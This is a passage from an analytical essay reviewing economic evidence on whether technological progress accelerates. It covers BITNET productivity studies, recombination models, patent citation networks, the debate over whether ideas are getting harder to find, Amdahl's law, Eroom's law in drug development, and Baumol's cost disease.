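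Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, studied individual output by following the careers of 3,771 life scientists over 25 years, using the dates when their institutions joined BITNET. Early- and mid-career scientists gained, but later-career scientists did not. The 2010 version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covers 3,114 scientists and again finds that access to BITNET raised output and widened collaboration. Women and scientists outside elite institutions gained the most, and women at non-elite universities published 18 percent more papers.

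Papers are a weak measure of progress, so patents are a useful comparison. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, counted university patents by inventors living within 15 miles of each campus. After a university joined BITNET, these patents rose by 0.3 per 100,000 residents relative to universities that joined later. This increase was 34 percent of the average at connected universities. The estimated increase was only about 11 percent in a statistical model better suited to the many universities with few patents.

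Other findings about the patents fit the idea that BITNET helped scientists share knowledge. Most of the extra patents came from new teams of inventors, and all of them were linked to scientific papers, directly or through the patents they cited. But the average patent received about 13 percent fewer citations than before, so the extra patents were probably less valuable than the rest. Wernsdorf and colleagues found no clear effect on company inventors without university ties. They cite an earlier study by Forman and van Zeebroeck that found no effect of basic internet access on inventors in firms.

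### A one-time gain or a rising rate

The timing of the gains suggests a one-time increase. Agrawal and Goldfarb found that collaboration rose for about three years after both universities had joined, then stayed at the higher level. Wernsdorf and colleagues found that patent gains were still growing four years after a university had joined, when their measurements end. This could be because inventions take time or because the network itself was growing. Three connected universities can form 3 pairs, while 365 can form more than 66,000. But this source of growth runs out once nearly all universities have joined.

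None of these studies could have detected a lasting rise in the growth rate of research. They compare connected universities with unconnected ones, and the comparison ends when the last universities join. They would also miss an acceleration that affected all universities equally, because it would not change the difference between the two groups.

A one-time step is likely to be modest. Suppose BITNET had made researchers everywhere 11 to 34 percent more effective, the range of the estimates for patents. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the growth equation implies that the level of technology would eventually be 3 to 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

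Email cut the wait for a colleague's message from days to seconds. Faster networks can't repeat that gain, because cutting the wait to milliseconds would make little difference. Later networks allowed video calls and access to large databases, but each of these removes a different delay, and only once. Networks can keep speeding up research only if they keep making new kinds of tools possible, such as AI research assistants.

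## How advances spread between fields

Computers have helped many sciences, but a feedback loop also requires the field that was helped to improve the one that helped it, and often it doesn't. *Bridging Distant Ideas* recounts how scientists used existing algorithms to sharpen the Hubble Space Telescope's blurred first images, and how doctors later adopted the same algorithms for early screening. This benefited patients, but better screening doesn't lead to better telescopes.

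### New ideas from old ones

One reason to expect advances to compound across fields is that many inventions combine existing ideas, and each invention can become part of later combinations. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman compared this process to crossing plant varieties and based a model of economic growth on it.

The number of possible combinations of ideas rises extremely fast. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example with 100 initial ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs yield a useful new idea, the next period starts with 149 ideas. The 49 new ideas create 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas, for a total of 210. The total then rises to about 320, 610, 1,900, 19,000 and 1.8 million. It grows by 41 to 52 percent in each of the first three periods, which looks roughly exponential, but by factors of about 10 and 94 in the last two.

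But researchers have to test the pairs. If they can test only 10,000 a year and find 100 useful ideas among them, the total number of useful ideas grows linearly, no matter how many pairs remain. If their capacity grows by 4 percent a year, so does the yearly number of new ideas. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the ability to generate ideas than by the ability to work them up into usable form. Recombination guarantees a large supply of candidates, but progress accelerates only if the capacity to test them keeps growing faster.

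Most combinations are also no better than what people already have. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes, twenty allow a million and thirty allow a billion. If each extra point of quality makes a recipe ten times rarer, the best of a thousand recipes scores about 3, the best of a million about 6 and the best of a billion about 9. Ten more ingredients therefore add only about three points, so quality grows exponentially only if the number of ingredients does. If excellent recipes were much less rare, growth could be far faster.

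### Why some technologies gain more from shared ideas

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) uses recombination to explain why technologies improve exponentially but at very different rates. In its model, all technologies draw on one pool of working ideas. For example, telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting all use the way light reflects inside a dense material. Each year the ideas pair off, and each pair has a probability P of producing a new one. Because there are half as many pairs as ideas, the pool grows by a factor of 1 + P/2. If P is 0.25, it grows by 12.5 percent a year.

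A fixed pool of basic ideas can run out of combinations. If each idea can appear only once in a combination, five ideas allow 31 combinations and ten allow 1,023. Science adds new basic ideas to the pool, using instruments that technology provides. Basnet and Magee give the example of lens grinding, a craft that made better telescopes possible and so led to discoveries in astronomy.

In their simulations of this two-way help, the pool started with five basic ideas and grew by about 13 percent a year when science often contributed new ones. When science rarely contributed, growth fell to between 4 and 6 percent, with long halts. But in simulations that started with 20 basic ideas, growth stayed near 12.5 percent however often science contributed. In this model, mutual help kept exponential growth going without making it accelerate.

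Each technology then turns the shared ideas into better products at its own rate:

improvement rate = growth rate of the pool × A / d

A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in the design. Shrinking the features of a chip by 10 percent raises its computing speed per unit of volume by more than a third, so A is about 3. Enlarging a blast furnace by 10 percent raises its capacity per dollar by about 10 percent, so A is about 1. The other factor, d, is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, including that part. When d is high, improving one part often makes another worse, and engineers have to abandon the improvement. If d were 2 for the chip and 4 for the furnace, the chip would improve by about 18 percent a year and the furnace by 3 percent.

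Basnet and Magee compare only two technologies, and they say that testing the role of A would take reliable figures for at least ten. Chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines, and A accounts for a factor of three or four. Their model predicts that if the shared pool started to grow faster, every technology's improvement rate would rise in the same proportion. The long records of clocks and land transport show no such rise. Lienhard found that both improved at steady rates.

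The exponential growth also depends on the assumption that research effort grows with the pool of ideas. Every idea gets a new trial each year, so a pool twice as large needs twice as many attempts at invention. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would stall without this increase. They point out that patents, research spending and the number of engineering graduates have all grown roughly exponentially. This makes the assumption plausible for the past, but it also means that growth in the model comes from rising research effort as well as the stock of ideas.

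### When AI makes distant ideas easier to combine

AI could help researchers connect fields that few people know equally well. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models how firms would respond. In its model, each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more knowledge when they succeed. A successful firm then earns monopoly profits until the next innovation displaces its product.

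As AI takes over a larger share of research tasks, research becomes cheaper for a firm, and combining distant ideas becomes relatively easier. But rivals have the same AI, and a breakthrough that combines distant ideas gives them more to build on, so they displace the firm sooner. Beyond some level of automation, the risk of being displaced outweighs the advantage, and firms return to combining similar ideas.

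In the main simulation, firms combine the most distant ideas when AI does about 80 percent of the tasks. With further automation they combine less distant ideas, but knowledge still grows faster because innovations arrive more often. With other parameter values, the distance between combined ideas peaks at about 25 percent automation, and knowledge grows fastest at about 70 percent. Past 70 percent, more automation slows the growth of knowledge, although knowledge still increases.

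These percentages come from illustrative parameters rather than estimates from data, so they are not forecasts. The main model also assumes that the price of AI rises in step with knowledge, which keeps growth constant at any given level of automation, so it can't show whether ever cheaper AI would make growth accelerate. It does show, more narrowly, that making spillovers easier does not necessarily speed up progress, because firms may choose not to pursue the most valuable ones.

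### Following citations between fields

Economists can use patents to trace spillovers. Each patent cites earlier ones, so if battery patents often cite chemistry patents, economists infer that knowledge flowed from chemistry to batteries. However, patent examiners add some citations themselves, and much scientific knowledge never appears in a patent. The view that citations represent causal relationships between patents, which *Patent citation network analysis* reports, is therefore too strong. Citations also miss most of the help that research tools give. For example, a chemist who designs a molecule on a computer has no reason to cite the patents on the computer's chips.

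Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, mapped the citations among 1.8 million US patents. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to measure how much each field drew on others (its "upstream" fields) and how long the knowledge took to arrive. They then used earlier patenting in the upstream fields to predict each field's patents from 1995 to 2004.

Two fields with similar patenting rates in 1975–1984 illustrate the method. About a quarter of the outside knowledge used in chemical coatings came from a miscellaneous branch of chemistry, and a similar share of that used in nuclear and X-ray technology came from electrical measurement. Over the next decade, patenting grew much more in that branch of chemistry than in electrical measurement. After 1995, patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

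Among 36 broad fields, those predicted to produce 10 percent more patents actually produced about 8 percent more. Part of this could be because large fields stay large. After Acemoglu and colleagues removed each field's average and the yearly changes common to all fields, the figure was still 8.5 percent. Among 353 narrower fields, it was between 3 and 4 percent.

Suppose that two fields relied only on each other and that these figures measured the help between them. With the estimate for broad fields, a gain would shrink to 72 percent of its size on each round trip between them (0.85 × 0.85). With 0.35, a typical estimate for narrow fields, it would shrink to 12 percent. But the study removes changes common to all fields, including any acceleration they share, so it can't rule out a wider feedback loop.

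A field's ten most important upstream fields had a clear positive effect on its patenting, but the next ten and all the others had no detectable effect. Kerr (2016), in a summary of *Innovation network*, notes that advances rarely affect very distant fields. The results also depended on keeping at least some computer and communication fields in the data. This may be because computing was the main source of the effect, or because its patent boom in the 1990s produced much of the pattern.

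Liu and Ma also found that patenting in upstream fields predicted later patenting in downstream fields, but not the reverse. Two fields that cite each other can still help each other, though often unequally. For example, computer peripherals drew more on computer communications than computer communications drew on peripherals.

### Linked fields that grow together

In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) used a longer record of 9.83 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, sorted into about 650 fields. A field tended to grow quickly when the fields it cited grew quickly. This correlation became stronger over time, and it disappeared when they redirected the citations at random. It also held under an older classification that puts each patent in only one main class, so double counting does not explain it.

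The links between fields also improved forecasts. Pichler and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 2002 and predicted patenting in each field for 2003 to 2017. Their errors, measured as a percentage of the actual number of patents, were on average 20 percentage points smaller than those of standard forecasts. The network forecasts were significantly better for 41 percent of fields and significantly worse for 18 percent.

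Pichler and colleagues also used their model to estimate how close the whole network is to explosive growth. Let *q* be the percentage by which research everywhere becomes more productive when knowledge in every field grows by 1 percent. If *q* is above 1, growth explodes. They estimated *q* at 0.85 from yearly growth rates, 0.93 from five-year rates and 0.94 from ten-year rates. At 0.85, past knowledge multiplies the growth that comes from rising research effort by almost 7, and at 0.94 by about 17.

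If these estimates are right, technology falls just short of the threshold. In the growth equation from earlier sections, the estimates correspond to diminishing returns (β) of only 0.06 to 0.15 for the network as a whole, whereas economists who measure productivity get about 3 for the US economy. Some of this gap arises because counting patents is different from measuring productivity.

The method may also overestimate *q*. The main equation has no term for events that affect patenting everywhere, such as a war or a change in patent law. Such events make a field's growth resemble its neighbours' even if the fields don't help each other. The comparison with random citations shows that the links matter, but it doesn't remove this bias from *q*.

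### Closed loops

Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, looked for loops without using citations. They sorted the patents of about 500,000 firms in more than 3,000 regions from 1980 to 2011 into 121 technology classes. They drew an arrow from one class to another if regions that specialised in the first later specialised in the second more often than chance would predict.

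They then searched for an autocatalytic set, a group in which every class receives an arrow from another member, so that the group contains at least one closed loop. In the early 1980s, the set consisted almost entirely of chemistry and metallurgy and accounted for about 10 percent of patents. In the last decade of the data, it included just over half of all classes and accounted for almost 80 percent of patents. By 2011, it included classes from every broad section of technology except textiles and paper.

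This is the best evidence that many fields now help one another, but the pattern could have other explanations. A region might move from chemistry to electronics and back because of its universities or one large employer. Patents were also scarcer in the early years, which may have hidden some of the links from one field to another.

The arrows also don't show how strongly one field affects another. Napolitano and colleagues illustrate their approach with a simple model in which a one-way arrow produces linear growth and any closed loop produces exponential growth. But the model leaves out diminishing returns, which can make growth fade even in a closed loop.

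### How strong the help is

Premise 4 therefore has only partial support. Spillovers between fields do occur, and some probably form loops, but they are uneven and often stronger in one direction. Patent counts also don't show whether the spillovers are strong enough to compound.

In a study of 28 technologies cited by Basnet and Magee, Benson and Magee found no correlation between a technology's improvement rate and either its number of patents or its use of outside knowledge. Pichler and colleagues likewise leave open how patenting translates into lower costs. A field can double its patents while its products barely improve, and better computers can speed up its research without adding any citations.

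## Whether new ideas take more and more research

Patent counts don't measure how much technology improves, so economists have also compared research effort with results such as denser chips and higher crop yields. They usually find that maintaining the same percentage growth takes more and more research. This is the main objection to accelerating returns, because better tools and help from other fields may only offset the growing difficulty of research.

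The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the product of two factors:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

If a field grows by 10 percent a year with 1,000 researchers and later needs 5,000 to grow at the same rate, its research productivity has fallen to a fifth of what it was.

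Bloom and colleagues measure effort in "effective researchers", which they calculate by dividing research spending by researchers' pay. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the evidence, gives an example. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, all adjusted for inflation. Both budgets come to 1,000 effective researchers, even if half of each pays for equipment. But the equipment budget has quadrupled, and each dollar of it buys far more computing. If better computers made research easier overall, research productivity measured this way should have risen, but Bloom and colleagues found that it fell.

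### From chips to the whole economy

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year, while the number of effective researchers working on chips rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. The table sets this beside other results from the study, as reported in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* and by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*

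| Area | Progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | transistors per chip up 35 percent a year | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Major US crops, 1969–2009 | yields up about 1.5 percent a year | up 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop | down by about the same factors |
| Heart disease and several cancers | years of life saved | more clinical trials and articles | down 1.2- to 25-fold |
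| US economy since the 1930s | TFP growth slower than before | up about 20-fold | down 41-fold |

Bloom and colleagues also studied companies, which can profit from research in any technology. On average, firms needed more and more research to raise their sales, workforce, sales per worker or market value by a given percentage. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern in China and Germany. Company data are an imprecise measure, though, because a firm can also grow by entering a larger market with the same technology.

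Bloom and colleagues estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

### Why the small value for chips matters

These figures also give estimates of β, the strength of diminishing returns in the ideas production function. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), economists first used this equation for TFP and later applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. If λ is 1, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, an 18-fold fall over 43 years is about 6.7 percent a year, and dividing that by yearly growth of 35 percent gives a β of about 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5.3 percent a year while technology grew by about 1.7 percent, which gives a β of 3.1. If λ is 0.5, both values halve.

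Diminishing returns are weak in chips, the most famous example of research getting harder. At the chip industry's β of 0.2, each doubling of transistor numbers makes the next percentage gain only 15 percent harder. At the whole economy's β of 3.1, each doubling of technology makes it 8.6 times harder. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers because transistor numbers doubled more than 21 times, whereas technology across the economy only about tripled.

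The choice of units explains only part of this contrast. If engineers tracked the width of a transistor instead of the number that fit in a given area, β would still be only 0.4.

Even weak diminishing returns matter over decades. With β at 0.2 and research effort fixed at its 1971 level, the growth rate of transistor counts would have halved in about 14 years. By 2014 chips would have had about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about three million times.

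But a small β also makes extra effort unusually effective. If design software makes chip engineers 1 percent more effective every year, it eventually adds 5 percentage points to the yearly growth of chips. The same yearly gain for researchers across the economy adds only 0.3 points to the growth of technology.

A low β also reduces the spillovers needed for compounding. In the earlier example of software and hardware, where hardware's β was 0.2, spillovers of about 0.45 each were enough. If hardware's β were 3.1, they would have to exceed 1.76. A self-sustaining loop is therefore much more plausible within computing than across technology as a whole, which counts against Kurzweil's broad version of the law.

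### Why research gets harder

The simplest explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first, much as BP drilled the easy oil sites first. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) proposed another, the burden of knowledge. As a field matures, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer, which shortens their research careers, or specialise more narrowly, which forces them to work in larger teams.

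*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that Benjamin Jones found inventors making their first invention later in life and working in larger teams. It adds that he used a model to link these changes to economic growth and did not measure the effect in data. Later starts alone can't explain much of the 41-fold fall in research productivity in the US economy, because someone who begins research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a career.

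Better tools should help more with the time it takes to learn a field than with the shortage of easy discoveries. Good search software can speed up learning, but it can't add to the easy discoveries that remain. A new field can relieve both problems for a while, since it has easy discoveries left to make and little literature to learn.

Research may also have become less productive for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Clancy lists several proposed causes, including companies doing less basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the pressure on scientists to collect citations. Fort and colleagues cite a model by Ekerdt and Wu in which average productivity falls for a time as research draws in people who are less suited to it. If such causes matter, β partly measures how countries organise research, and better institutions could lower β.

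Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves put the objection to Kurzweil in a 2011 article. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen called this the "complexity brake". His main example was the human brain, which he thought researchers would have to understand in depth before they could build machines with human-level intelligence.

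Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. He argued that the genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes and that the brain repeats the same structures many times. He also thought scientists underestimate long-run progress because they concentrate on the next difficult step.

A short design can still take a long time to understand. Biologists could read the whole genome long before they knew what most of its variants do. But engineers have since built highly capable AI without a detailed theory of the brain, so Allen's main example was less of an obstacle than he expected. The chip data partly support both men, because exponential growth continued for decades, as Kurzweil expected, but took 18 times as many researchers.

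### Whether the finding depends on the measure

Guzey and colleagues object that the result for chips depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold from 1971 to 2014, because chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 with only 18 times as many researchers.

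Bloom and colleagues accept that their definition is a convention and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That is the relevant question for accelerating returns, which require at least exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues agree that exponential growth in chips almost certainly takes more research than it used to.

The definition reverses the result only when β is below 1. When β is exactly 1, constant research effort brings the same absolute gain every year. In an example from Clancy that is close to this case, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while maize yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, so the growth rate of yields slowed from 1.5 to 1 percent. When β is above 1, even the absolute gain per researcher falls. In the whole economy, that gain fell about 12-fold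 while technology roughly tripled.

Guzey and colleagues also point out that Bloom and colleagues used more than one definition of ideas. Crop yields and life expectancy both rose roughly linearly, but the study measured crops by percentage growth and medicine by years of life gained. They calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold in percentage terms. With a logarithmic definition of ideas, it would have risen slightly. The medical results are therefore harder to compare with the others.

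The figure for the whole economy has a different weakness, because TFP is a poor measure of invention. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Guzey and colleagues conclude that TFP should never be used to measure innovation. A more cautious conclusion is that the β of 3.1 describes how research effort relates to productivity, which also depends on recessions, regulation and how well markets work.

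The 18-fold figure for chips is uncertain too. It includes all research at the main chip companies, some of which had nothing to do with semiconductors. When Bloom and colleagues counted only semiconductor research, the increase was 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that a few further assumptions, such as that talented engineers moved into software, could remove the increase entirely, though they don't believe it was zero. An 8-fold increase would put β for chips at about 0.14, which would make a loop within computing slightly more plausible.

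A more basic objection is that progress consists largely of new kinds of technology. People replaced horses with cars instead of breeding faster horses. Research could therefore get harder within each technology without getting harder overall, which would fit Lienhard's finding that newer technologies improved faster than older ones. Bloom and colleagues answer that research productivity also fell by their broader measures. Years of life saved include the benefits of antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy, and TFP covers every industry. However, TFP misses much of the value of new products, especially free ones such as Wikipedia.

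### Harder to find, or harder to profit from

Bloom and colleagues compare research effort with growth and infer from this how readily research produces ideas. Fort and colleagues examine two steps separately, from research to patents and from patents to growth. Their data cover private US employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Over that period, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, the same divergence that Bloom and colleagues found.

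The first step, from research spending to patents, did not weaken. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.5 percent at the start of the period and 4.6 percent at the end. But among publicly traded companies, which earlier studies often relied on, patents per dollar were lower at the end than at the start.

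The second step did not weaken either. In the first five years of the data, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose patent stock grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that firms' own patents could not account for declined from the 1990s on. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now gain less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at excluding rivals.

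Asterisk similarly argues that markets are the problem. It cites research by Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within the average American firm kept growing as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

However, patents may have become easier to get or more attractive to file. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* reports that US applications more than tripled between 1984 and 2003 and had risen more than sixfold by 2015. Fort and colleagues try to allow for this by also counting citations from other firms and counting "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures ended higher per research dollar than they began, though breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell sharply. These measures also miss the many useful ideas that are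 never patented.

Even taken at face value, the patent results don't show that β is zero. If a fixed research budget yields 100 patents every year, a stock of 1,000 patents grows by 10 percent in the first year but by only 5 percent once it reaches 2,000. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, patents per dollar have to rise as fast as the stock. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the number of new patents each year and the growth rate of the stock. They found that the stock grew faster over the period, but research spending had also tripled. Their results are good evidence that inventiveness hasn't collapsed, but they only weakly support the idea that growth is self-reinforcing.

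The dispute matters for forecasts about AI. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, more researchers, including artificial ones, would be the right remedy if the problem is that each researcher achieves less, but more inventions would help less if markets fail to turn them into growth.

### How long research effort can keep growing

Technology can keep growing exponentially while research productivity falls if research effort rises fast enough, as it did for chips. Clancy reviewed studies of technologies, companies and whole economies and found few exceptions to the rule that steady percentage growth takes rising research effort. But he adds that rising effort has at least partly made up for falling productivity, so technology has not necessarily stagnated.

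If the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years, it will need about 14 times as much in 50 years and 200 times as much in a century. If a country with a constant population starts by spending 3 percent of its income on research, and researchers' pay rises in line with income, research would take 96 percent of its income after five doublings, or 65 years. For chips, another 43 years at the old rate would require a further 18-fold increase in research effort by 2057.

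Well before that point, effort would grow more slowly, and so would technology. With a β of 3.1, if effort grew by only 1 percent a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3 percent a year. Countries that now do little research could postpone this slowdown by doing more, and machines that do the work of researchers could postpone it much longer.

### Whether science itself is slowing

The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, mainly because there are more scientists. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author barely changed during the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. This fits Price's assumption that the number of papers grows with the number of researchers.

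Physics World's *Knowledge grows step-by-step despite the exponential growth of papers, finds study* (2024) describes an attempt by physicists to measure knowledge using 213 million papers published between 1800 and 2020. Their index measures how much the network of papers and citations reduces uncertainty. The number of papers grew exponentially, but the index grew linearly in every discipline.

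After some major breakthroughs, however, the index kept growing linearly, but at a different rate. The researchers argue that these changes in slope create an illusion of exponential growth. But if most of the new slopes were steeper, the long-run trend would be accelerating. Xiangyi Meng, a physicist who was not involved, found the linear result surprising and thought growth might be slightly faster than linear.

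Nobel Prizes give another rough measure of whether discoveries are getting harder to make. According to Clancy, nearly 90 percent of science Nobels before the 1970s went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half now. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two prize-winning discoveries. Among discoveries made since the 1940s, the scientists showed no clear preference for those from more recent decades. If the best discoveries are about as important as before but far more people are looking for them, each researcher now contributes less.

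A better-known claim is that papers have become less disruptive. The Economist reports that Michael Park and colleagues analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in 2023. Their index runs from −1 to 1, and a paper scores high if later papers cite it but not the work it cites, which suggests that it has made the older work unnecessary. Average scores had fallen steeply since the 1950s.

Vincent Holst and colleagues later argued that database errors produced most of the fall. About 970,000 papers had a perfect score of 1, mostly because the database listed no references for them. Holst's team checked a random sample of 100 such papers and patents and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did have references. These errors were more common for older work, which made it look more disruptive than it was. Park and colleagues replied that they still found a meaningful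 decline after making the suggested corrections, and the two teams disagree about which database to use.

Longer reference lists are another possible cause. Papers that cite more works are more likely to cite both an earlier paper and that paper's sources, which lowers the earlier paper's score. Alexander Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the growth in citations and concluded that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. The index is therefore weak evidence for a slowdown. Even if average disruptiveness did fall, the total number of disruptive papers may not have, because the number of papers has grown so much.

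In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher Chollet (2012) gave a theoretical reason to expect linear progress. He accepted that discoveries speed up later research and that the number of scientists grows exponentially, but argued that discoveries also become exponentially harder, and that the two effects cancel out. This claim is more pessimistic than that of Bloom and colleagues, because in their equation exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress even if β is high.

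Chollet illustrated the argument with a simulated field of 100 possible discoveries, each with random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Each researcher in turn spent the same amount of effort on the best remaining combination of discoveries. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself, and concluded that its progress would stall unless its computing resources grew exponentially.

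The simulation supports the idea that early researchers take the best discoveries, but it does not support the exact cancellation. Impact fell by 61 percent from the first researcher to the second and by only 21 percent from the second to the third, whereas an exponential decline would have kept the percentage constant. The result also depends on a fixed supply of discoveries. Chollet acknowledged that new fields add to the supply, but he assumed that finding new fields gets harder in the same way. He offered no data for this assumption. He also cited AI as a field of slow, linear growth, shortly before deep learning transformed it.

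## How slow steps hold back fast ones

Even if ideas got no harder to find, better computers might speed up research only a little, because most projects include steps that computers barely affect. Suppose a project takes ten years, six for calculations and four for laboratory work. If the calculations become instantaneous, the project still takes four years, so it runs 2.5 times faster. If calculations had taken nine of the ten years, the project would run ten times faster.

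Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. In general:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original total time spent on the improved step, and s is how many times faster that step becomes.

| Share of time in the improved step | Step 10 times faster | Step 100 times faster | Step instantaneous |
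|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60 percent | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Accelerating returns require repeated boosts, but here each boost is smaller than the last. If computers double in speed every two years, the first doubling cuts three years from the ten-year project, but the fifth cuts only about ten weeks. Exponential improvement in one step therefore gives the whole project a limited, one-time speed-up.

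The law assumes that the amount of slow work stays the same, which isn't always true. If better simulations show a chemist which half of the planned experiments would fail, the laboratory work shrinks from four years to two, although no experiment runs any faster.

### Cheaper chemistry, more expensive drugs

The tools for developing drugs have improved rapidly for decades. In a 2012 review, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell about tenfold, and DNA sequencing became far cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost per approved drug doubled about every nine years from 1950, making it roughly 80 times higher by about 2010. Scannell's team called this trend Eroom's law, from "Moore"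 spelled backwards.

They proposed four main causes. One is the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to improve on the good old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Another is that regulators have become more cautious and ask for more evidence of safety. A third is that companies tended to add staff and money without getting more drugs in return. The fourth is that the industry put too much faith in basic research and brute-force screening. It tested far more molecules against single proteins, but success in those tests is a poor guide to whether a drug works in people.

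Only part of this is a bottleneck in Amdahl's sense. The Beatles problem resembles the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and overspending is a management failure. But the other two causes fit the pattern well, since the early steps were cheap and the trials that supplied the evidence were expensive.

In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated that a drug spent about 31 months between its first synthesis and its first test in people, 81 months in trials and 16 months in regulatory review. Making the first stage instantaneous would shorten the total from 128 months to 97, a speed-up of only 1.3 times. Trials and review had also become slightly slower, up from a combined 90 months in the group's 2003 study.

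Better predictions of which drugs will succeed could help more than faster chemistry. DiMasi's team estimated that about 12 percent of drugs that entered trials reached the market. Doubling that share would roughly halve the trial spending per approved drug, even if trials took just as long.

The rise in costs per drug paused around 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Proposed explanations include genetic evidence about which proteins to target, and a shift towards cancers and rare diseases, which have fewer good treatments to beat and often allow smaller trials. If genetic evidence did help, cheap sequencing contributed by improving the choice of drugs to test. But the number of approvals may overstate the recovery, because a drug for a few hundred patients counts the same as one for millions.

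### From one project to the economy

The economist William Baumol described a similar effect across industries, known as Baumol's cost disease. Performing a string quartet takes as many hours of work as it did in Beethoven's day. But musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity rises, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

The effect of a sector with slow productivity growth on the whole economy's growth depends on whether people can replace its product with that of a faster sector. Nordhaus illustrates this with an economy that produces information and handicrafts. Suppose productivity grows by 20 percent a year in information and 1 percent in handicrafts, people always consume the two in the same proportions, and workers move between the sectors as needed.

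| Year | Information's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 9.7 percent |
| 10 | 15 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 20 | 3 percent | 1.5 percent |

Neither sector slows down, but overall growth falls towards 1 percent, the growth rate of handicrafts. The same happens more slowly whenever the two products are complements, meaning that their elasticity of substitution is below one.

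Nordhaus looked for this effect in 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol's argument predicts. But this shift slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information services such as telephones and the internet took a larger share of spending even as their prices fell.

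Businesses' use of computers fits the complements case better. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Firms bought far more computing power, but its price fell even faster.

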